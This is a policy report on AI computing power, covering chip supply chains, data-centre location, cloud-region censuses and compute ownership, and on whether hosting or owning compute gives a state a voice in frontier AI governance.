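# Computing Power, Digital Infrastructure and a Region's Voice in Frontier AI Governance

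## What frontier AI runs on and who makes its rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in a few countries and belong to a few firms. Many governments and researchers argue that a region that lacks these chips, access to the best models, and dependable electricity and networks cannot take a full part in deciding the rules for frontier AI. Others argue that influence comes mostly from a large market, good law, expertise and the standing to bring the parties together. Both arguments depend on how the technology works and where its rules are written.

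The AI systems that count as "frontier" change over time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no minimum amount of training computation. Its definition also includes the agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools) and robots that developers build on frontier models.

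In AI, the noun "compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that people also use the word for a rate of calculation. This rate is measured in floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

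### From a chip design to a user's answer

Making a large language model begins with designing an accelerator, a chip built for the calculations AI needs. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. This work mainly requires skilled engineers and the money to pay them. Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

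Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC's plants, most of them in Taiwan, produce nearly all the world's AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, which now relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

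The etched silicon, called a logic die, can't be used for AI until TSMC packages it with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of that memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic production. If so, another logic plant alone would have done little to increase the supply of AI chips that year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that the memory shortage may last at least through 2027.

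The finished accelerators go into a data centre, a building full of servers, storage and networking equipment. A data centre needs electricity, cooling, fibre links, land, construction crews and a great deal of capital. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack, so operators have to cool it with liquid. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes one site in Abilene, Texas, that will serve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The site needs about as much electricity as Seattle, and building and equipping it takes some $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and around two years.

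Firms that develop AI models often do not own the data centres they use. OpenAI rents its computing capacity, principally from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and was using an estimated 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba are among the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers. According to the IEA, capital spending by five technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026.

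To train a model, the developer feeds it large amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Training requires data, algorithms, researchers and compute, and compute costs the most. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform that many.

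Published prices for a training run understate what developers spend, because developers also pay for many runs that outsiders never see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If that ratio is typical (it covers one company in one year), a newcomer who budgets for one successful run has covered only about a tenth of the compute spending. However, a newcomer who learns from the leaders what works can skip much of the exploration.

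The last stage is inference, the running of the finished model for users. A user's question travels over the network to a data centre, where accelerators compute the answer and the network carries it back. Each answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but there are billions of them. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA's 2026 judgement that AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference".

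Most developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot take it back. This frees users from depending on the developer, but serving a frontier-sized model to thousands of people still takes accelerators in a data centre.

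### Why distance matters for some work and not for other work

No customer is waiting for a response while a model trains, so the developer can put the site wherever power is plentiful, even a continent away from any customer. The chips, however, have to be close together because they constantly exchange data. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected training inside single sites to remain the norm for another two years, though it called this far from clear.

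Distance from the user adds little to the time a chatbot takes to respond. Epoch AI calculates the delay for a model in Texas and a user in Tokyo, about 10,000 kilometres apart. A signal travelling at two-thirds of the speed of light covers that distance in 50 milliseconds. The model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words, so the signal's round trip adds about 1% to the wait.

Other uses are less forgiving. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the total delay of a request into four parts:

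total delay = (user to service) + m × (service to distant computer) + queue + running time

Here m is the number of times the service must call the distant computer before it can finish. A job can run at a site only if the total delay is short enough for the user. For one plain question, m is 1. If an agent calls the model fifty times during a task, the tenth of a second for each round trip between Texas and Tokyo adds up to five seconds. Even one such trip might be too slow for a self-driving car or a video game.

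Legal limits and stored data narrow the choice of site further. Luo and Yang's model excludes any site where the law forbids the processing. It also accounts for the burden of moving what a service has stored, such as conversation history or copies of the model itself. Their results come from a stylised simulation, so they identify what keeps inference in place but do not measure how much of it stays there. Cloud companies meet these needs by selling capacity in cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres offered under one place name. A bank in Brazil might pick a São Paulo region for speed, or because its regulator wants the data kept in the country.

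*The IEA Weighs in* cites the same IEA report to show that data centres still tend to cluster near people and fibre networks. This fits poorly with the Texas–Tokyo calculation. Part of the explanation may be that most large data centres also do ordinary computing, which still benefits from being close to people and networks.

### Why regulators look at compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the current form of the argument that hardware gives governments a way to govern AI. They compare compute with a model's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rate it high on four properties: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. They rate no other input high on any of the four. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and each property has limits.

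Frontier data centres are detectable because they are huge, draw enormous power and keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Sastry and colleagues concede that someone determined to avoid detection could build underground. The larger limitation is that satellite photographs cannot show whose model is running inside.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical, and whoever holds them can cut off everyone else's access, which isn't possible with a published algorithm. But exclusion works imperfectly, because chips are also small and valuable, and people smuggle them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls.

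Regulators can count chips and the operations in a training run. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ operations, a level that no publicly known model had then reached. Grok 4 used about five times that much in 2025. But training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from later refinement and from extra compute when the model is used. A threshold on initial training compute does not account for either source of improvement.

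The supply chain has held up best as a basis for control, though its concentration is very uneven. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

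| Step in the chain | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The last two rows look almost competitive because the index counts firms, not countries, and seven or eight rival companies can all answer to the same one or two governments. Higher up the chain, a single refusal can stop everything below it. Akimitsu argues that the danger there is losing the input altogether, since even a steep rise in its price would barely change the cost of the finished product.

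Proposals for international control build on the concentration of chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out a scheme in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a controlled facility. According to the paper, this is feasible because so few plants can make the chips and nobody could currently build another plant in secret.

All four properties favour whoever already controls a step in the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that the governments using compute as a policy tool were mostly a handful in the Global North. A country that only buys chips or rents time on them can't restrict other countries' access in the same way, and its own access can be cut off.

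### Where people make the rules

No single body governs frontier AI. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions (what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it). States keep their power over markets, strategic inputs such as chips, and the firms themselves. The rules come from seven kinds of sources.

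- Company policy: developers decide how to test and release their own models, and in 2025 twelve of them published or updated documents setting out how they plan to manage the risks.
- The home states of developers: these governments have legal authority over the firms and over what leaves their territory, which is how the United States can restrict sales of advanced chips.
- Regulators of large markets: the European Union, through the AI Act it adopted in 2024, sets conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million people, and those conditions reach foreign firms too.
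- Technical standards bodies: organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization write the detailed specifications for testing and risk management that laws and contracts can then adopt.
- International summits: governments and companies have met periodically since 2023 to issue joint declarations and voluntary commitments.
- United Nations bodies: these are open to nearly every state and produce recommendations, scientific assessments and policy dialogues.
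- Networks of national testing institutes: government bodies that examine AI models compare their methods and results with one another.

States make most of the binding law on AI, and Chesterman describes international responses as overwhelmingly non-binding. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. The UN also examined seven leading international initiatives on AI governance that year and found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while at least a hundred states had joined none.

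## What it means to call compute a precondition for participation

Counting who has joined an AI initiative shows little about who changed it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating and drafting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but none of them had signed it by July 2025, as Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*.

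Attendance lists can overstate participation. Delegations from 163 countries came to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) describes participation in AI rule-making as "formally broad", but control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts as concentrated in few hands. To check whether participation depends on compute, researchers must first specify what level of participation they mean.

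### Five degrees of participation

In roughly ascending order of effect, a state can:

1. attend, so that its delegates are in the room and may speak;
2. contribute evidence, so that other parties use its findings to judge a claim or a proposal;
3. set the agenda, by getting a question onto the list of things to decide or keeping one off it;
4. shape the text, so that the final wording differs because of what it proposed or opposed;
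5. enforce or refuse the result, by making developers obey a rule or by rejecting the rule at a cost it can bear.

Voice is the ability to change what is discussed or decided, so attending alone is not enough. The other four count as voice if something would have gone differently had the state been absent.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) likewise distinguishes being invited from having a chance to shape agreements. Its suggested criteria for admitting participants include technological capability and established AI research infrastructure, alongside governance experience and geographical diversity. Organisers could make infrastructure a precondition even for attending, simply by requiring it.

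Okolo and Raji set a much higher standard. They want countries outside the West to help originate agreements, and they do not count being invited to the sidelines or signing a finished draft as participation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly treats setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards as the marks of substantive participation.

Agenda-setting is easy to miss because much of it happens through procedure. The UN will review its Global Digital Compact in 2027. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that a little-watched decision about the review's scope could settle much of the UN's role in governing technology. He argues that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and that everyone else pays to adapt.

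A country's scientists can contribute evidence even when its government cannot. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI includes researchers from Uganda, Burkina Faso and Cabo Verde, but they serve in a personal capacity, and their work does not give their governments any means of testing a model.

The degrees do not form a strict order. A state that had no part in shaping a text can still refuse it, and sometimes the refusal matters. For Chesterman, perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement is that a regime must be global to be effective, since bad actors can move or hide their location. If so, a country with no AI industry can gain leverage by withholding its cooperation, but only over rules that fail when one country stays out.

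### Necessary, sufficient or enabling

In ordinary English a precondition is a necessary condition, but many people who apply the word to compute seem to mean something weaker. Let C mean that a state has compute, and V that it has voice at some chosen degree. Then compute is

- necessary if V never occurs without C;
- sufficient if V always occurs with C;
- enabling if P(V | C) > P(V | not C) among states that are otherwise alike, where P is the probability of having voice.

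A single state with a voice but no compute is enough to refute the claim that compute is necessary for a voice, and one with compute but no voice is enough to refute the claim that it is sufficient. No single case can refute the claim that compute enables a voice, so testing it requires comparing many states. That comparison is hard to make because rich states tend to have data centres, good universities, large diplomatic services and attractive markets all at once.

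Causation may also run in reverse. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in AI computing services across 85 countries. Hardware dominates the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Modest frictions in regulation, finance and trust can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Lokshin concludes that institutional credibility, including enforceable data governance and stable regulation, is the binding constraint on exports. The model does not measure political influence. But if it is right, some states will have compute partly because they already govern well, and a simple correlation between compute and voice would overstate the effect of compute.

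"Having compute" is ambiguous too. A state may own the machines, host machines that someone else owns, or only have access to machines abroad. These three meanings, five degrees of participation and three strengths of condition combine into 45 different claims, and writers often word several of them almost identically.

### Four routes from infrastructure to voice

Advocates argue that computing power gives a state a voice in AI governance through jurisdiction, bargaining, evidence and implementation. Each of these four arguments rests on a premise that they seldom state.

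Jurisdiction is the most direct way that hosting compute gives a country a say in AI governance. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) starts from the fact that data centres are physical sites, and every state, large or small, can enforce its laws on its own territory. A developer who wants to train a model in a country must bring its algorithms and data to a site there. The host can demand an audit before training begins, and so influence which systems reach the world market. A country whose chips are suited only to running finished models can decide which systems run locally, but has less say over how developers make them. Most countries hosted no AI compute from the six large cloud companies in the paper's survey.

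The argument assumes, without saying so, that the developer will stay and that the host's law will prevail. Models can be trained far from where they are used, so a developer who dislikes one country's audit may be able to train in another. Cloud companies also answer to their home governments. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can use warrants to demand data that US companies hold anywhere in the world. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) accordingly treats the physical location of cloud infrastructure as something that may matter little to a customer.

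Undisputed legal authority may have little practical effect. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which requires the ability to see and control what a system is doing. A government can have full legal authority over a building without knowing which model is running inside. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* goes further, placing sovereignty less in territory than in the power to shape the defaults of AI systems, which their makers can update remotely.

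Compute matters for bargaining because a state negotiates badly when a supplier can cut it off. An August 2026 op-ed from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, says the power to set prices, decide what may run and switch off access lies wherever the compute is, and cites export controls on advanced chips as proof. Internet Policy Review's *Is procurement the missing piece of the digital sovereignty puzzle?* reports that the dominant cloud companies control over 70% of the world market, and that laws on data or platforms usually arrive after a government already depends on those companies. But governments took on this dependence through their own purchases, which suggests that a state has most leverage just before it signs a contract, when it may own no machines.

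This route assumes that a supplier would carry out its threat to cut off a customer over a dispute about AI rules, and that the customer has no alternative. A company that cuts off one government loses revenue and frightens its other customers. A home government that orders the cut-off may care less about those effects. Open-weight models offer a partial alternative. According to SAIIA, this is why Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though someone else still owns the chips it runs on.

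States that lack compute may have other sources of pressure. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that shutting out the Global South would anger influential communities inside the leading countries, some of which have large immigrant populations from the excluded states. This argument relies on a guess about public opinion, so the pressure looks less firm than a threat to cut off a ministry's servers.

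Evidence matters because much of frontier AI governance depends on technical claims. When a developer declares a model safe, a government that cannot test it has to trust the developer or another government. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Most UN members therefore rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

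This is an argument for more compute only if compute is what is missing and other people's tests are inadequate. The panel's own finding weakens the first assumption. Many advanced economies could afford the machines, but the panel finds that they are short of expertise. The second assumption is more plausible, because a test written in English for American users may miss failures in Wolof or in a rural clinic.

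Implementation is the least direct route. If an agreement requires incident reports, somebody has to receive them over a working network and act on them. A state that has applied a rule can tell negotiators from experience what is practical, and others have more reason to believe its promise to comply. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* treats global governance as insufficient because people experience AI's harms locally. It uses Kenya and Ethiopia to examine the harm that weak institutions cause, and recommends national bodies to oversee AI.

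This argument assumes that rules fail because infrastructure is missing, and that negotiators listen to the people who apply those rules. The first assumption fits poorly with South Africa's experience. In April 2026 its communications minister withdrew the draft national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references were found to be fabricated. According to SAIIA, the department had used generative AI to draft the policy and had not checked the result. More computing infrastructure would not have caught the error. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) argues more broadly that local infrastructure also needs AI literacy, technical skills and institutions. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue called for "capacity, not access alone", but they also listed computing power and connectivity among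 the gaps that decide which countries can govern AI.

### Does authority belong only to owners?

SAIIA's op-ed makes the strongest version of the claim: "Rule-writing authority accrues only to those who own what the system needs." The word "only" makes ownership a necessary condition for writing the rules. The op-ed also says that whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else, which makes ownership sufficient as well. A single counterexample would disprove either claim, and the European Union's power to regulate foreign developers through its market is an obvious candidate.

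The op-ed itself contains some contrary evidence. It reports that over 80 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that makes wider access to compute an objective, and that 29 countries founded a Chinese-initiated AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. SAIIA grants that these steps created more room for rival approaches to the rules, even though they brought no new chip plants or electricity. If that can happen without a change in who owns the compute, then agenda-setting, at least, does not simply follow ownership. The strong version of the claim is more plausible for enforcement.

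The strength of the claim also depends on how broadly "what the system needs" is read. AI companies need customers, data, minerals and electricity as well as chips. If all of these count, almost every influential state owns something the system needs, and the claim rules out very little.

Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues, much as SAIIA does, that countries that do not control their digital infrastructure do not control the rules for it. His example is the US military's use of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Each such contract settles questions about acceptable use and safeguards, and the populations it affects have no formal way to contest the terms. The example illustrates the power of private contracts well, but it is weaker evidence for the importance of data centres, since a foreign country with plenty of its own servers would have had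 no more say in that contract.

*Global AI Governance* (2025) likewise claims that Southern nations "cannot meaningfully participate" because of the computing gap. The word "meaningfully" is risky here because if participation counts as meaningful only when compute backs it, the claim is true by definition and no case could count against it. Stating what degree of participation is meant avoids this problem.

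Lehdonvirta and colleagues make a more careful, conditional claim. If compute becomes a critical point at which states govern AI, they write, physical infrastructure may prove essential for independent regulation: "A nation's computational power then equals, to an extent, its political power." If governments instead regulate AI mainly through markets or liability law, having the chips would give a state little additional political power.

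They also present compute as one of several means of enforcing AI rules. It could empower states that lack the others, such as authority over developers, which the United States has, or over an important market, which the EU has. Rich countries that host no public cloud AI compute may be able to compensate with diplomacy and money, while poorer ones have few prospects of governing through compute. On this account, compute is closest to being necessary for poorer countries, which are also the least able to buy it.

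The two versions also differ in that SAIIA writes about ownership, while Lehdonvirta and colleagues write mostly about location. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre has leverage in their account, but in SAIIA's it only uses computing power that someone else owns. The hedged version is better supported, but its evidence only shows where chips are. The link between hosting chips and holding political power is still an argument, and nobody has yet measured it.

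### Dependency, exclusion and fragmentation

A third account is about access. Connerly (2026), in *Compute as Power*, reports on an event at Duke University and calls access to compute a prerequisite for building AI, spreading its use and shaping the global rules. Participants identified three connected risks:

- Dependency: countries rely on other people's infrastructure and lose bargaining power over price and access.
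- Exclusion: researchers and governments without affordable compute cannot build, test or audit AI systems.
- Fragmentation: over time, countries develop uneven capabilities and incompatible rules, which makes shared standards harder to agree.

Dependency is the bargaining route from the perspective of those who lose out, and exclusion is the evidence route from the same perspective. Fragmentation is a separate problem because it harms everyone who wants common standards, including countries with plenty of compute.

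The link between unequal compute and fragmentation looks weaker than the other two. AI rules are already scattered across more than 40 types of instrument, as Chatham House notes in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), and some of the remedies need very little computing power. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which countries could do by agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. SAIIA sees the differing rules of the BRICS countries (a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) as a deliberate response to unequal capacity, and thinks these countries could still bargain together.

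*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) treats voice and access as separate aims. It lists limited compute as one barrier alongside concentrated power in AI development, English-centred data and unevenly distributed talent. This makes compute look much more like an enabling condition for participation than a necessary one.

### Two invented states

A foreign cloud company owns and runs a large data centre in Marenia, and the government rents capacity there. The government employs nobody who can test an AI model. Velland has no data centre but has a strong team of testers, who rent machines abroad and query developers' models over the internet. Both countries are UN members, and neither has a big market or a leading AI company. The table gives a judgement of how far each could participate in frontier AI governance.

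| Degree | Marenia (data centre, no testers) | Velland (testers, no data centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Yes | Yes at the UN; perhaps not at a summit that selects for infrastructure |
| Contribute evidence | Only about the site, such as its size and power use | Yes, as long as suppliers allow access |
| Set the agenda | Sometimes, on energy or hosting | Sometimes, when its tests expose a problem that others missed |
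| Shape the text | Little on technical clauses | Yes, on testing and reporting |
| Enforce or refuse | Partly: it can inspect, license or close the site | Weakly: it can ban a model at home and publish its failures |

Marenia has real authority over the site. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention, and Marenia could pass the same law without testing any models. It could also threaten to close the site, but its own ministries run on those machines, and the owner might move the training work elsewhere. If a treaty banned models with some dangerous capability, Marenia's inspectors could not tell by walking through the building whether one was running there. In the negotiations, its delegates would have to rely on an ally or the cloud company for their technical views.

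Velland does better in the middle of the table, but it relies on machines that others own. A developer can close Velland's account, and a cloud company can end the rental. If the model is open-weight, Velland can keep a copy, but it still needs chips to run it. Velland uses compute that it neither owns nor hosts, so it would be wrong to call it a state without compute. Testing a model requires some usable computing power almost by definition, but the machines can be in another country.

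Hosting is therefore not enough to contribute evidence about models, and neither hosting nor ownership is necessary. Enforcement is less clear-cut. Suppose Marenia hired half of Velland's team. The testers could examine a model before its developer was allowed to run it at the site, and the inspectors would finally have findings to act on. The data centre would then add far more to Marenia's voice than before. An average across all states could therefore make compute look nearly useless even if it mattered a great deal to those that already had testers.

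## Where AI computers stand and who controls them

A data centre gives a government a say over AI only if it is in that government's territory and the company running it obeys that government. Researchers have counted the countries that host AI chips, but it is harder to check whether the companies there would obey the host government, because a company can be subject to two governments at once.

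### Which countries host AI chips

The first census of AI chips by country dates from October 2023, when Lehdonvirta and colleagues went through the websites and ordering pages of six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. All six run public clouds, which anyone can pay to use. Customers must choose the region where their work will run, so the companies list their regions and the chips available in each. The team checked every region for five Nvidia GPUs: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020, the H100 from 2023, and two versions made for the Chinese market.

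They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, which together was almost as many as the rest of the world. The newest chip, the H100, was much scarcer. Eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands offered it, and no region offered either of the versions made for China.

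The team then sorted countries by the best chip available there.

- The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, which suit training. It had 17 members, including the United States, China, India, Japan and several EU countries. (The census treats Hong Kong as a separate member.)
- The "Compute South" had nothing newer than the V100, which is slow for training but adequate for inference. Its 13 members included Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.
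- The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else. None of the six companies offered GPUs there.

Only a government in the Compute North could effectively require audits before training, by telling cloud companies to turn away customers who had skipped them. A government in the Compute South could check finished models, for instance by demanding a certificate before a medical chatbot ran on local machines. The Compute Desert has no such machines to regulate. A government there could still ban the chatbot or fine hospitals that bought it, but this power comes from its control over a market and doesn't depend on having a data centre.

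Developers can escape such an audit by training elsewhere, but the ten experts the team interviewed (five researchers, three people from the cloud companies and two from policy) mentioned some reasons to stay. Some European customers have data that they cannot legally take out of Europe, and voice assistants work badly when the server is far away. Most of these reasons apply to particular customers or to inference. The Compute North therefore has authority over training, which is the easiest work to move, while the Compute South has authority over inference, which developers sometimes have a reason to keep where it is.

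Hosting AI computers also looks like a poor guide to which countries already have a voice in AI governance. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, 13 of the organisation's 38 mostly rich members had training-grade chips in the 2023 census, and four more had chips for inference only. That leaves 21 members in the Compute Desert, including Belgium, Denmark, Poland and Spain, which all voted on the EU's AI Act in 2024.

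The researchers acknowledge large gaps in their census. They could see whether a region offered a type of chip but not how many, so a region with a few dozen H100s counted the same as one with tens of thousands. The companies keep these quantities secret, and no interviewee gave a figure. Interviewees agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip, so better data would likely show even greater concentration.

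The team also left out custom chips such as Google's, private clusters such as Meta's, and government supercomputers. As a result, Finland falls in the Compute Desert even though LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Kajaani, has 11,912 AMD GPUs. Taiwan falls in the Compute South with a single V100 region, even though most of TSMC's plants are there.

### What newer counts add

The same team's second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, June 2025), added three European cloud companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies it covered have roughly 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they ran 225 regions, of which 132 in 33 countries had AI accelerators. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough for training, and in the other nine only for inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries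 are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries, but its regions also total 132, with 87 run by American companies, 39 by Chinese and 6 by European.

The rise from 17 training-capable countries to 24 probably reflects some real spread of chips, but the second census also covered more companies, which would raise the count by itself. Interviewees in the first census offered two explanations for the American lead. New chips may reach Nvidia's home market first, in which case the gap should close with time. Cloud companies may also prefer a few very large sites, because few customers do groundbreaking AI work and developers elsewhere can send their training jobs to the United States. In that case the gap should last. The rise in the number of countries with a training chip fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because neither census counts how many chips each country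 has.

In South America, by contrast, the number of countries fell. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with V100s in 2023, but only Brazil remained in the later census. South Africa was still the only African country listed. The cloud companies may have retired their old chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them. In either case, a country can drop out of the census because its chips are old, even if none of its data centres have closed.

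The OECD has since automated the count. Its software queries the ordering systems of seven cloud companies and, as the OECD's *AI compute* explains, ranks each location by the best chip on offer. The V100 is now in the second of four tiers, able to adjust and run a model but not to train one. The OECD still can't tell how many chips there are.

Epoch AI tried to measure capacity directly by adding up the performance of the GPU clusters it could identify. It estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world total and China had 15%. All other countries shared the remaining tenth or so, including Germany, Japan and France, which used to be among the leaders in supercomputing. The 2025 cloud census makes AI computing look far more evenly spread than it is, since only 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips, or 20%, were in the United States.

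Epoch AI's percentages come from a sample that covers about 10–20% of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that uses the same data. Chinese owners also have good reason not to disclose their clusters, so the exact split between the United States and China could easily be wrong. But the sample would have to be very lopsided to have missed a third country with about as much computing power as China.

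Newer Epoch AI data covers more of the world's capacity. Its database of individual data centres, built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites by September 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares only two sites, not China's total capacity with that of the US. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a separate database of country totals, which combines chip imports from customs records with domestic production and so depends less on what owners choose to announce.

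Capacity matters because a frontier training run needs many chips in one place. Of the 24 countries with training-grade chips in a public cloud, most could host the training of a modest model and therefore audit it. Very few could demand to audit a frontier model before it is trained, because no one would train one there.

Governments also own a shrinking share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that private companies had 40% of it in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. So in most places, a government that wants to direct what AI computers do has to give orders to a company.

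### Location, ownership and chip supply

Compute sovereignty is the degree to which a country hosts, owns and can supply the compute it depends on. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into three levels: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips.

Fewer countries qualify at each level. In the second census, 33 countries had AI chips on their territory. If domestic companies must also run the data centres, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify, according to ITPro. This short list partly reflects the census's choice of nine large companies, which may have missed smaller local providers in other countries. Requiring domestic chips as well leaves only the United States and China, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which charts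 the Oxford data and finds that American companies supply over 95% of the accelerators.

The American share of the world's AI compute therefore depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

| What is counted | American share | Source of the figures |
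|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | 20% | ITPro |
| The same regions, by nationality of the cloud company | 66% | The Decoder |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | about 75% | Epoch AI |
| All AI compute, by owner (five companies only) | 71% | Epoch AI |
| AI accelerators, by nationality of the supplier | over 95% | Voronoi |

The jump from 20% to 66% between the first two rows is the most important one for other governments. About 61 of the 132 regions, nearly half, are outside the United States but are owned by American companies. Whether the host government or the US government controls them depends on whether control is judged by location or by ownership.

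Each level gives a government a different kind of power. A government can inspect, license or tax a site on its territory, or cut off its electricity. Authority over the owner lets it regulate daily operations, including who may rent the machines and what records the company keeps. Authority over the chip supplier mostly affects future purchases, through export licences, because installed chips keep working. But accelerators become outdated quickly, so a country that can't buy new ones would fall behind within a few years.

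Policy at one level may do nothing for the others. A government that wants reliable access during a shortage might sensibly attract a foreign data centre, even though the centre would use local electricity, water and land. If the government is mainly worried about foreign officials reading its citizens' files, a foreign-owned data centre in the capital helps much less.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

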